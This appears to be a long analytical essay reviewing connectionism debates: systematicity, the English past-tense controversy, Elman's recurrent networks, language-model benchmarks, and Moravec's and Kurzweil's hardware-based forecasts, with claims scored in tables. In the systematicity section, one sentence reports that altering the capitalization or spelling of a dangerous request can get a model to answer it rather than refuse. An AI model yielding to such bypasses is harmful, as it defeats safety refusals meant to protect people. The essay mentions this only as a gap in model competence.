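Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks of a general design "neither produce systematic behavior" nor explain systematicity. Their claim about behaviour goes well beyond their experiments, which involved one small network and some variants of it. The results may not apply to large networks such as GPT-3, which has about 125,000 times as many weights and learned from ordinary text instead of coloured discs. In the one direct comparison, Lake and Baroni gave their task to GPT-4, which scored 58 percent,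 below the human score. However, GPT-4 is an old model by the standards of December 2026.

Griffiths and four colleagues, including Lake, make the case for large models. They observe that conversations with these models do not bring to mind the "piecemeal cognition" that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. A model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Even with GPT-2, a much weaker model, about 67 percent of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

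They also question how systematic people are. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. *Systematicity redux* reports that some critics went further and denied the premise that thought is systematic. That seems excessive, because a person who misjudges an argument can still understand every sentence in it.

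Griffiths and colleagues admit that large models still have odd gaps. Changing the capitalization or spelling of a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it instead of refusing. They think that networks are still less compositional than people, but that "the gap is smaller than ever before".

Psychologists used to infer symbols in the mind from behaviour that only symbol systems could then produce. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this inference is much weaker now that networks produce similar behaviour. They would still use symbols to describe the problem that a mind solves, as aerodynamics describes the problem of flight. They would use networks to describe how the mind solves it, as an account of feathers and muscles describes how a bird flies.

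Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably have replied that language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics produced by people who already think systematically. In ordinary English, for example, nearly any name that can come before "loves" can also come after it. A network that learns this regularity has picked up systematicity from what people wrote, but this does not explain how people came to think systematically. Griffiths and colleagues accept that training on the products of symbolic systems seems critical. They also point out that a child hears perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, and that networks trained on so few are much less impressive.

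### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

Researchers can now look for structure inside a network directly, instead of inferring it from behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues describe several findings. One concerns how GPT-2 continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the network finds it in roughly three steps:

1. Some of its attention components detect that one name, John, has occurred twice.
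2. Others suppress the repeated name.
3. A further group copies the name that is left into the output.

The procedure works on whichever name is left over, not just Mary. This resembles what Fodor and Pylyshyn called a structure-sensitive process, one that applies to anything of the right form. But the procedure fails after small changes to the sentence's grammar, where a proper rule would still work.

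Some patterns of activity in a network also behave like symbols for operations. Researchers can record a network's activity while it works through a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of each word. If they add this activity to the network while it processes something unrelated, it starts giving opposites there too.

Researchers have also returned to Smolensky's tensor products to study networks that nobody designed to use them. McCoy (2025) hypothesizes that networks develop this structure by themselves. Researchers test this by training a set of tensor products to imitate a network's internal patterns and measuring how close they come. McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky first tried this in 2019. The imitation worked well for small networks that had learned to store and reproduce sequences of digits. But for four networks trained on real sentences, adding up the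 words without any roles did almost as well. So networks can develop this structure when a task requires it, but the 2019 results gave little sign that they did so for ordinary language.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: networks can implement a symbol system | Possibility | Right |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: gaps "should proliferate arbitrarily" | Possibility | Partly right |
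| Fodor and Pylyshyn: networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory" | Possibility | Wrong |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: networks do not explain systematicity unless they implement a symbol system | Explanation | Undecided |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: little of human thought consists of statistical inference | Explanation | Undecided |
| Smolensky: learning to represent language is not feasible "in the short term" | Timing | Right |
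| Smolensky: if networks do learn it, people will still need to explain how | Explanation | Right |
| Smolensky: ignoring the symbolic approach would "probably doom" networks to simple tasks | Method | Wrong |

The verdict on gaps treats Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence as a forecast about networks in general, as most readers have. Lake and Baroni's 2018 networks had enormous gaps, and their 2023 network still had many. Large language models have some, but these are exceptions to a broad competence, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn expected gaps to be the norm. Read strictly, the sentence covers only networks without structured representations, so it would not apply to large models if they turn out to have them.

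Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could gain memory only by gaining units, which would change its connections and make it a different machine. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it can process a longer text without new weights. Many networks do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on, but this limit on performance does not follow from the nature of networks.

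When Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that connectionists should settle for a modest role, they claimed that networks were really machines for computing statistical relations. They agreed with Steven Pinker and Alan Prince that children need more than this to learn past tenses. Networks trained on the statistical task of predicting the next piece of text can do far more than anyone in 1988 would have called modest. Their success does not show how much of human thought works in the same way.

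Smolensky was right that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak, and the research on mechanisms inside GPT-2 confirms that a working network still needs explaining. But he also thought that researchers would have to find ways of building the strengths of symbolic computation into networks. The developers of GPT-3 did not give it a grammar or a scheme for binding words to roles. It learned whatever structure it has from text. (Systems that call a calculator or a proof checker do get some help from explicit symbols.)

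### What would settle the explanation claim

Better scores on behavioural tests will not settle whether networks explain systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave perfectly. Three other kinds of evidence would help.

The first is whether systematicity appears reliably. Woydt and colleagues point out that a single systematic network would not contradict the 1988 argument, but a general training method that dependably produces such networks would. The most useful experiments would use training data in which the symmetry is incomplete, for example with many names that occur only before "loves". If ordinary networks regularly went on to handle those names in both positions, this would show that they tend towards systematicity rather than just copying it from the training data.

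Researchers would also have to establish how such a network does it. They could look for a pattern that stands for John in both aRb and bRa, swap it with the girl's pattern, and check whether the network behaves as if the two people had changed places. If this worked across many sentences, the network would be using reusable parts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call it an implementation, though it might be nothing like the symbol systems psychologists had in mind. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes between implementing some language of thought and implementing one already proposed, and only the first matters to the 1988 argument. If the network were systematic but researchers could find no such parts, it would be the first clear counterexample to the argument.

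Finally, the claim is about people, so the network would have to resemble them. It would have to learn from about as much language as a child hears and make the same kinds of mistakes as people, at similar speeds.

Even then, the two sides would need to agree on what counts as a part. John's pattern (1, 2) can be recovered exactly from the sentence's pattern (4, −2, 3, 1), although (1, 2) appears nowhere in it. Smolensky counted such a pattern as part of the sentence, but Fodor and McLaughlin did not. If researchers find patterns like this in a large language model, one side could conclude from the experiment that the model is a symbol system, and the other that it is an alternative to one.

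## Whether networks could learn language from examples

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about thought in general, but the most detailed dispute about networks and language was over the English past tense, where researchers could compare a network's mistakes with children's.

Young children often say "came" and "went" correctly, then start saying "comed" and "goed", and take several years to return to the correct forms. Adults don't say "goed", so psychologists concluded that these children had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. Children also apply the rule to invented verbs. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jean Berko, many children gave "ricked" as the past tense of "rick".

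### A network without a rule

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the second PDP volume, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to produce the same behaviour without giving the network any rule. Their network has 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. It has no hidden layer, and every input connects to every output, which makes 211,600 weights.

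A set of active units doesn't show what order the sounds come in, so the model divides each word into overlapping groups of three. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, not counting those that include the start or end of a word. A unit for each would have required about two billion weights, so Rumelhart and McClelland used coarser features that many triples share, such as "stop consonant, vowel, nasal consonant".

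The network learned by Rosenblatt's old rule, not by backpropagation. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the rule raised every weight to it from an active input by 1. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the rule lowered those weights by 1.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how this can lead to "goed". Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6 and one from 7 to 8, so there are 18 possible patterns. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on these two examples, and it learned both fairly well. Then they trained it on all 18. Seventeen of them pushed the weights towards swapping, so the network began turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8. After 500 sweeps it had adjusted enough weights to get the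 exception right again.

The full model learned in a similar way. It began with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 more passes through the whole set. For about the first 20 of these passes, the network favoured regularized forms of common irregular verbs over the correct ones. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

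Rumelhart and McClelland had kept 86 rarer verbs out of training to test the network. It got more than 90 percent of the sound features of their past tenses right, and its possible answers included "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged". They concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

### Membled and toureder

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the MIT psychologist Steven Pinker and the Brandeis linguist Alan Prince called the model a tour de force and then criticized it in detail.

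When the network had to produce a whole word instead of choosing among likely answers, it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", "toureder" for "tour", "typeded" for "type", and something like "squawked" for "squat". For six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no answer was strong enough to count. Pinker and Prince judged that it had failed seriously on 20 of the 72 new regular verbs, or 28 percent. Rumelhart and McClelland had used a more generous count, in which the correct form was among the strong answers for 60 of the 72. They also pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that no adult is stumped by "soak", and that a theory of how children learn also has to explain how they come to speak as adults do.

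Several other objections concerned what the network could represent:

- "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no triples in common. Oykangand, an Australian language, has two different words, "albal" and "albalbal", with exactly the same triples.
- "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, so a network that receives only sounds cannot give "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other.
- The regular rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network had only learned associations between particular sounds, so it could fail on a verb unlike those it knew.
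- The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged. No human language forms words by reversing them.

Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was to the training schedule. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 percent just as the network began to make childlike errors. They checked records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, and found that about half the verbs the children used were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. The adults around Eve used irregular verbs about three times as often as regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated the change, but they expected a child's growing vocabulary to have a similar effect. It didn't in these records, so their claim to have accounted for "all of the major features" of how children learn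 the past tense was wrong.

### One model or all networks

Most of these faults were specific to the 1986 model. A network can process sounds in order, learn from a realistic mixture of verbs, or receive information about meaning that distinguishes "ring" from "wring". The objection about reversing words is more general, because a network that learns every possible pattern equally easily can't explain why human languages use only some of them.

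Pinker and Prince left open whether networks could learn the past tense, though people often remember them as having said that networks could not. They denied having said this within months, in an online exchange with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)*, Pinker and Prince (1988) wrote that "there may be some nets that can learn it" and that they wanted to know which theory was true of people. In their longer paper, they had found no reason to predict with certainty that networks with hidden layers would fail, or to predict that they would succeed.

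They did make a narrower forecast that other networks linking patterns of sound in this way would also fail on regular verbs. They already had one example from Egedi and Sproat at AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had built a three-layer network that used backpropagation and a different way of representing sounds. Its successes and failures were virtually the same. Harnad asked how many attempts had been made so far. He was agnostic about the future of networks but expected that a good statistical learner could easily pick up "add -ed" as the default from a representative sample of verbs.

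### The case for built-in grammar

Pinker and Prince believed that children have to learn the English past tense, but are born with the categories they need to learn it, such as "word" and "root". In one of their examples, from ice hockey, a player who hits someone with a raised stick has "high-sticked" him, not "high-stuck" him, because the verb comes from a noun, and verbs made from nouns are regular even when they sound like irregular ones. Children hear very few verbs from which they could learn this, yet speakers agree about it.

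This is a small instance of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. The standard example is how "The man is happy" becomes the question "Is the man happy?" A child could explain this by either of two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". The first produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake that Chomsky said children don't make. He thought children heard too few sentences of this kind to rule out the first rule from experience, and concluded that they never consider it because the right kind of rule is built in.

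In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold gave a proof that seemed to support this view. It applies to a set of languages whose sentences are strings of the letter a. One language allows only "a", another allows "a" and "aa", and so on, and one more allows strings of any length. A learner hears only correct sentences, and nobody corrects its mistakes. If it settles on the unlimited language, the true one might be a limited language that contains everything heard so far, and no later sentence will expose the error. If it never settles on the unlimited language, it fails when that is the true one. So no method can learn every language in the set.

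Gold's learner has to succeed whatever order the sentences come in, and it cannot use how often forms occur. A learner that predicts the next word can use this information. If it predicts "goed" and the word that appears is repeatedly "went", it lowers the probability of "goed", so the absence of a form becomes evidence against that form. Gold's proof therefore doesn't show that networks can't learn grammar from examples. Any learner needs some bias towards certain answers, and the dispute is over whether a child's biases have to be specific to language.

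Chomsky had rejected statistical learning long before the revival of networks. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had probably ever occurred in English. He inferred that any statistical model would treat them as equally unlikely, although only one is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira found that a simple statistical model that grouped words into classes assigned the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher.

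Pinker restated his doubts about networks in *The Blank Slate* (2002). He argued that people combine ideas into new propositions about who did what to whom, and that a generic, uniform network is too simple to do this without machinery such as rules and variables. This was a forecast about design, and it was easier to test against later events than anything in the 1988 paper.

### Elman's networks

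The psychologist Jeffrey Elman had meanwhile found a way to train a network on sentences without giving it any information about grammar. The network reads one word at a time and predicts the next, and the word that actually follows serves as the correct answer. After each word, the network copies the activity of its hidden units into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the following word. This lets the network use what it has read so far.

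Elman (1990) trained such a network on 10,000 very short artificial sentences made from 29 words. As in Hinton's family-tree network, the input units carried no information about what the words meant, but the hidden units developed similar patterns for similar words. The patterns for nouns were separate from those for verbs, and the patterns for living things were separate from those for objects. A word's pattern also varied with its context, and Elman suggested that this could represent both the word's general type and its particular uses.

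Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that the design could learn a complete but very small grammar. They trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar, and it learned to recognize them perfectly. Its hidden units kept track of the whole path through the grammar, not just the latest symbol.

In 1991 Elman moved on to sentences with clauses inside them, using about two dozen words. The network had 26 inputs, 70 main hidden units and 70 context units, or about 6,800 adjustable weights if each layer was fully connected to the next. After "boy" it predicted a singular verb or "who", and after "boys" a plural verb. It often predicted the correct verb form even when a clause separated the verb from its subject, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" agrees with "boys" and not with the nearer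 noun "Mary".

Elman reported in 1993 that his network failed on complex sentences at first, but succeeded if it started with simple sentences or with a short memory that gradually grew. He suggested that children might benefit from their limitations in the same way. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found that starting this way gave no advantage and could even hurt learning.

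Elman was right that networks could learn word classes and grammar by predicting the next word, as large language models now do. But his own experiments used tiny artificial languages, and he did not discuss training a network on much of what people had written. GPT-3 was trained on the same task, but with more than ten million times as much text as the 1990 network, and it used attention instead of context units.

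### Later tests

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network, which reads and writes sounds in order, to form past tenses. It learned nearly all of its training verbs and got about 99 percent of unseen regular verbs right. Harnad had expected this result, which shows that errors like "membled" are not inherent to neural networks.

They also reported that its answers for invented verbs resembled people's. A year later, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the network many times from different random weights and found that the resemblance varied widely between runs. Even when averaged over many runs, the network's answers matched people's less well than those of an older rule-based model. The network had learned English past tenses, but there was little evidence that it had learned them as people do.

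The evidence about people is also disputed. If people use a single rule for regular verbs, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. McClelland and Patterson report gradual learning and sensitivity to both sound and meaning, as networks predict, though McClelland was not a neutral judge. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had "won", but they thought it had drawn language research towards the statistics of what people hear.

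The evidence from language models is much clearer on grammar itself. BLiMP, a benchmark that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ by a small grammatical error. GPT-2 gave the correct sentence a higher probability about 82 percent of the time, while people agreed with the intended answer about 89 percent of the time. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the leading models of 2026 rarely make grammatical mistakes in English.

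Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. Since 2023, researchers in the yearly BabyLM Challenge have trained models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the number a child might hear, from sources that include transcribed speech and children's books. The best entries in the first year did better on the organizers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the organizers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. Using more computation often means training on the same text many times, while a child can't hear a year of conversation again.

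That much text seems to be enough to learn a good deal of grammar, even if the resulting models are weaker overall. But nobody has shown that a network can learn everything a child learns from the speech a child hears. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, so a text-only model has less information per word.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks cannot learn grammar | Possibility | Wrong |
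| Networks cannot learn it from what a child hears | Possibility | Undecided |
| Networks are good theories of human language | Explanation | Undecided |
| Chomsky, 1957: statistical models must treat both "colorless" strings as equally unlikely | Possibility | Wrong |
| Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986: their model accounts for all the major features of past-tense learning | Explanation | Wrong |
| Pinker and Prince, 1988: other networks that link patterns of sound will fail on regular verbs | Method | Partly right |
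| Harnad, 1988: a statistical learner can pick up the regular ending as a default | Possibility | Right |
| Elman, 1990: predicting the next word can teach a network word classes | Method | Right |
| Pinker, 2002: a generic, uniform network needs extra machinery such as rules and variables | Method | Partly right |

Pinker was partly right, because the transformer did add a new mechanism, attention. Griffiths and colleagues compare it to the way a symbolic computer looks up an item in memory, since information at one position can direct the network to another. But nobody had to build in grammatical rules, and the transformer is otherwise a fairly uniform stack of layers.

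### Whether a language model is a theory of language

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes three camps in the current dispute. Some linguists, including Chomsky, consider language models irrelevant to human language. Others, such as Steven Piantadosi, think the models undermine Chomsky's approach and could replace traditional theories. A middle group uses the models to test hypotheses.

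Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, makes a strong case for the models, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. Mańczak defined language as everything that people say and write, and thought that how often people use a linguistic form largely determines how it behaves. On this view, rules are very frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones. He also held that linguists should test an analysis by using it to produce language, as chemists confirmed the composition of water by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. Language models meet this standard, whereas generative grammar (Chomsky's programme of deriving sentences from formal rules) never produced a working system.

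The comparison with chemists making water is weaker than it looks, because the chemists knew exactly what they had combined, whereas nobody designed most of what a trained network contains. If language is defined as text, a good model of text is almost by definition a model of language, but this doesn't explain how a three-year-old learns to talk.

On the other side, Jordan Kodner and colleagues compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well by adding circles upon circles but was wrong about why they moved. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that the models don't separate what is correct from what is likely. Benchmarks like BLiMP partly address this objection because they test models on pairs of sentences that have nearly the same words and differ mainly in grammar.

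Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull went further in a 2023 *New York Times* essay and wrote that such systems learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Pinker and Prince had made the same point about reversed words. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by training small versions of GPT-2 on English and on scrambled versions of it, including some with reversed word order. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently. They therefore have some bias towards natural patterns, though the result doesn't show that it is the same bias as a child's.

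Suzuki and Sugawara think both sides are too quick to treat explanation as all or nothing. They compare language models to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are of the same type. The counters end up segregated even when this rule represents only a mild preference. The model refutes the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain what happened in any real city. In the same way, a network that learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules counts against the claim that such rules are necessary. It shows how learning could happen, but doesn't establish how children learn.

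In their view, a model could explain how people learn language only if it took in the same kind of input as people, broadly predicted their behaviour, and had internal workings that corresponded in some meaningful way to the brain's. Current language models don't meet these conditions. The past tense would be a good place to try building one that does, because researchers already have decades of records of what children hear and which mistakes they make.

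## Forecasts drawn from measured trends

Fodor, Minsky, Pinker and their opponents argued about what networks could do, but hardly any of them gave a date. A few other people estimated how much computing the brain does, measured how fast computers were getting cheaper, and calculated when affordable computers would match the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this most thoroughly and showed enough of his working for anyone to check it.

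Moravec forecast machine intelligence in general. He expected programs to rely more on learning as computers grew, but he didn't single out neural networks or any other learning method.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec had spent years on robot vision, so he began with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue that does roughly what some computer programs do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reaches a figure for the brain in four steps:

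1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

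The last step is the weak one, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much useful computing as the retina does. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that in 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so counting neurons would have produced only 10¹². Moravec also underestimated the retina's area, putting it at less than a square centimetre. Anatomists measure about eleven, and with that area his volume method gives about 3 × 10¹².

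Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or one-thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. Brain estimates ten times lower or higher would have implied efficiencies of one-third or one three-hundredth, and either might have sounded plausible too.

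### From the price of computing to a date

Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990 that sum bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS at that price would take a hundred-million-fold improvement, or about 26.6 doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

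| Doubling time from 1990 | Year in which $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| Two years | 2043 |
| 18 months | 2030 |
| 12 months | 2017 |

Moravec settled on "before 2030". His earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), had used the lower estimate of the brain's speed, 10 trillion operations a second. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed "before 2010" and a $1,000 personal computer would follow by 2030.

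### The same calculation with recent hardware

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 56 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, a little over half of Moravec's target. Neural networks usually work with less precise numbers, and Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080 had already passed 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in 2020. Graphics cards reach such speeds only by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and they run many other programs far more slowly. But vision programs and neural networks consist largely of that kind of arithmetic, so it seems fair to count the 1998 hardware forecast as right.

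The 1988 forecast for supercomputers was, if anything, too cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

Moravec's two ways of scaling up differ by at least a factor of 100. If the brain estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, the predicted date would move by less than seven years at the 12-month doubling time he saw in the late 1990s. Progress has since slowed. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu put the doubling time for graphics chips at about two and a half years, and at that rate the date would move by nearly 17 years.

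The table also shows how much brain activity would match the computation used to train a network. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations and that training computation has since grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If that growth has continued, a large training run in 2026 uses around 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

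| Operations per second to match a brain | When $1,000 buys that much (32-bit) | GPT-3's training, in years of brain activity | A large run of 2026, in years of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2008 | 3,200 | 7 million |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | About 2027 | 32 | 70,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | About 2044 | 0.3 | 700 |

By Moravec's measure, GPT-3 was trained with about as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 32, but it was far from humanlike. The models of 2026 are much better, but training them takes more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, by any of the three estimates. A brain's computing power is weak evidence of how much computation it takes to train a network, and Moravec did not estimate training computation separately.

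### Whether intelligence follows hardware

To support his forecast, Moravec used the history of AI to argue that progress in machine intelligence depends on computing power. General computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. He called this "the big freeze" and blamed it for the field's slow progress. Chess programs were an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to run them for publicity, and the programs improved steadily until one beat Kasparov.

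Moravec's second example was programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, these ran on machines of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-designed "feature detectors". After computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec concluded that larger programs have too many settings for programmers to adjust, so the programs have to learn them.

Later events support a loose version of this link, in that more computing made better AI possible. Neural networks took off when researchers could afford hardware that suited them, such as AlexNet's two graphics cards, which together managed about 3 trillion operations a second. Scaling laws later quantified the relationship between computation and performance. But computers matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's speed in 2004, and nothing humanlike followed for many years. Moravec correctly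 noted that those machines were not available for robotics, but even with access, nobody in 2004 had the training data or network designs to make good use of them.

Moravec was wrong to doubt that anyone would pay to build a mind on a supercomputer. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to build a single artificial human, since real people were plentiful and inexpensive. In the same article, he pointed out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large training sets and then pass the results to any number of robots. Companies now produce language models in much this way, and they spend far more than $20 million on a model because it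 can serve millions of customers. If a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes 100 days, its computers run at about 250,000 times the speed Moravec estimated for the brain.

### The dates that failed

Moravec's earliest forecast was wrong. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he thought human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade", through an Apollo-style project to connect a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such project would happen, and he instead predicted human equivalence on a supercomputer in about 20 years. He allowed 40 years in his 1988 book, and another 40 in the preface to his next book, *Robot* (1998).

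Moravec's robots were late as well. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected the next decade's computers to make "reptile-like sensory and motor competence" possible. Seven years later he still compared robots to insects. In the preface to *Robot* he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 did not exist, and he set new dates, partly from his own business plan. He expected factory vehicles to find their way through unmapped areas by about 2000, small vacuum robots to reach the mass market by 2005, and "universal" robots to do many different jobs by 2010. Nobody was selling a universal robot in 2010. The Roomba vacuum cleaner did go on sale in 2002, although early models mostly bounced around the room without mapping it.

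After that he expected four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He got this order by matching the size of each animal's brain to the growth of computing power. But language models were writing essays and computer code before any household robot could move around and handle objects as well as a monkey.

Moravec did better in the 1998 article, which pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already flooded. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and the highest peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Neural networks have since helped to prove theorems, while robots still struggle with housework, as the picture suggests. If conversation counts as social interaction, however, computers mastered part of that ability earlier than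 the picture suggests.

### Waltz, Kurzweil and Vinge

David Waltz was a computer scientist at Brandeis University and at Thinking Machines, which made a parallel computer called the Connection Machine. Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, uses a much higher estimate of the brain's processing power, from the mathematician Jack Schwartz. The Connection Machine, probably the fastest computer in the world at the time, fell short of that estimate by a factor of 20 million. Five of them would cost $20 million, the price of a top supercomputer, and fall short by a factor of 4 million. Waltz assumed a thousandfold speed-up every ten years, the goal of a US military research programme, and concluded that $20 million would buy the brain's processing power by 2012.

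He expected memory to take a little longer. He put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988. Memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, the same amount would cost $20 million after 30 years, in about 2017.

Both dates were too early. Titan, a supercomputer completed in 2012, cost nearly $100 million and could do up to 27 quadrillion operations a second. If each operation counts as 64 bits, $20 million worth of Titan falls short of Schwartz's figure by a factor of about 200. It exceeds Moravec's 1998 figure by a factor of more than 50. Whether hardware had caught up with the brain in 2012 therefore depended almost entirely on whose estimate one used. In 2017, 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of working memory still cost a few hundred million dollars, though that much disk storage was well within Waltz's budget, as he had predicted.

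Waltz was more cautious about intelligence itself, which he expected to take until "well beyond 2017" because researchers would still have to understand the mind, gather the knowledge and build the software. He saw "no way" to extend the traditional methods of symbolic AI to humanlike intelligence. He preferred systems that learn from examples, including neural networks, but only as modules of a larger system. He thought it very unlikely that a whole mind could learn its organization from random connections. Language models are some evidence against this, since their weights start out random, although people design the arrangement of layers.

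Two of his other expectations look better now than they probably did then. He thought machines would eventually absorb "book knowledge quite readily" from machine-readable encyclopedias and other texts, an idea missing from the connectionists' own forecasts. He added that deep understanding would also need perception and a grasp of the physical and social world. He also suggested that systems based on memory and association could propose solutions for traditional symbolic programs to verify, which is roughly how Claude and Lean divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

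The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the best forecasts of the period that included a date. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he noted that chess programs were gaining rating points at a steady rate and predicted that one would beat the world champion by about 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Kurzweil extended the trend in chess performance itself, so he did not need to know how much computing a grandmaster's brain does.

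In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach the resulting 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. By 2001 he had moved the date to 2023, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A $1,000 graphics card in 2023 was 100 to 400 times too slow, depending on the numerical precision used. Kurzweil used much the same price trend as Moravec and missed mainly because his brain estimate was 200 times higher than Moravec's. His book gave neural networks a prominent place, alongside search and simulated evolution.

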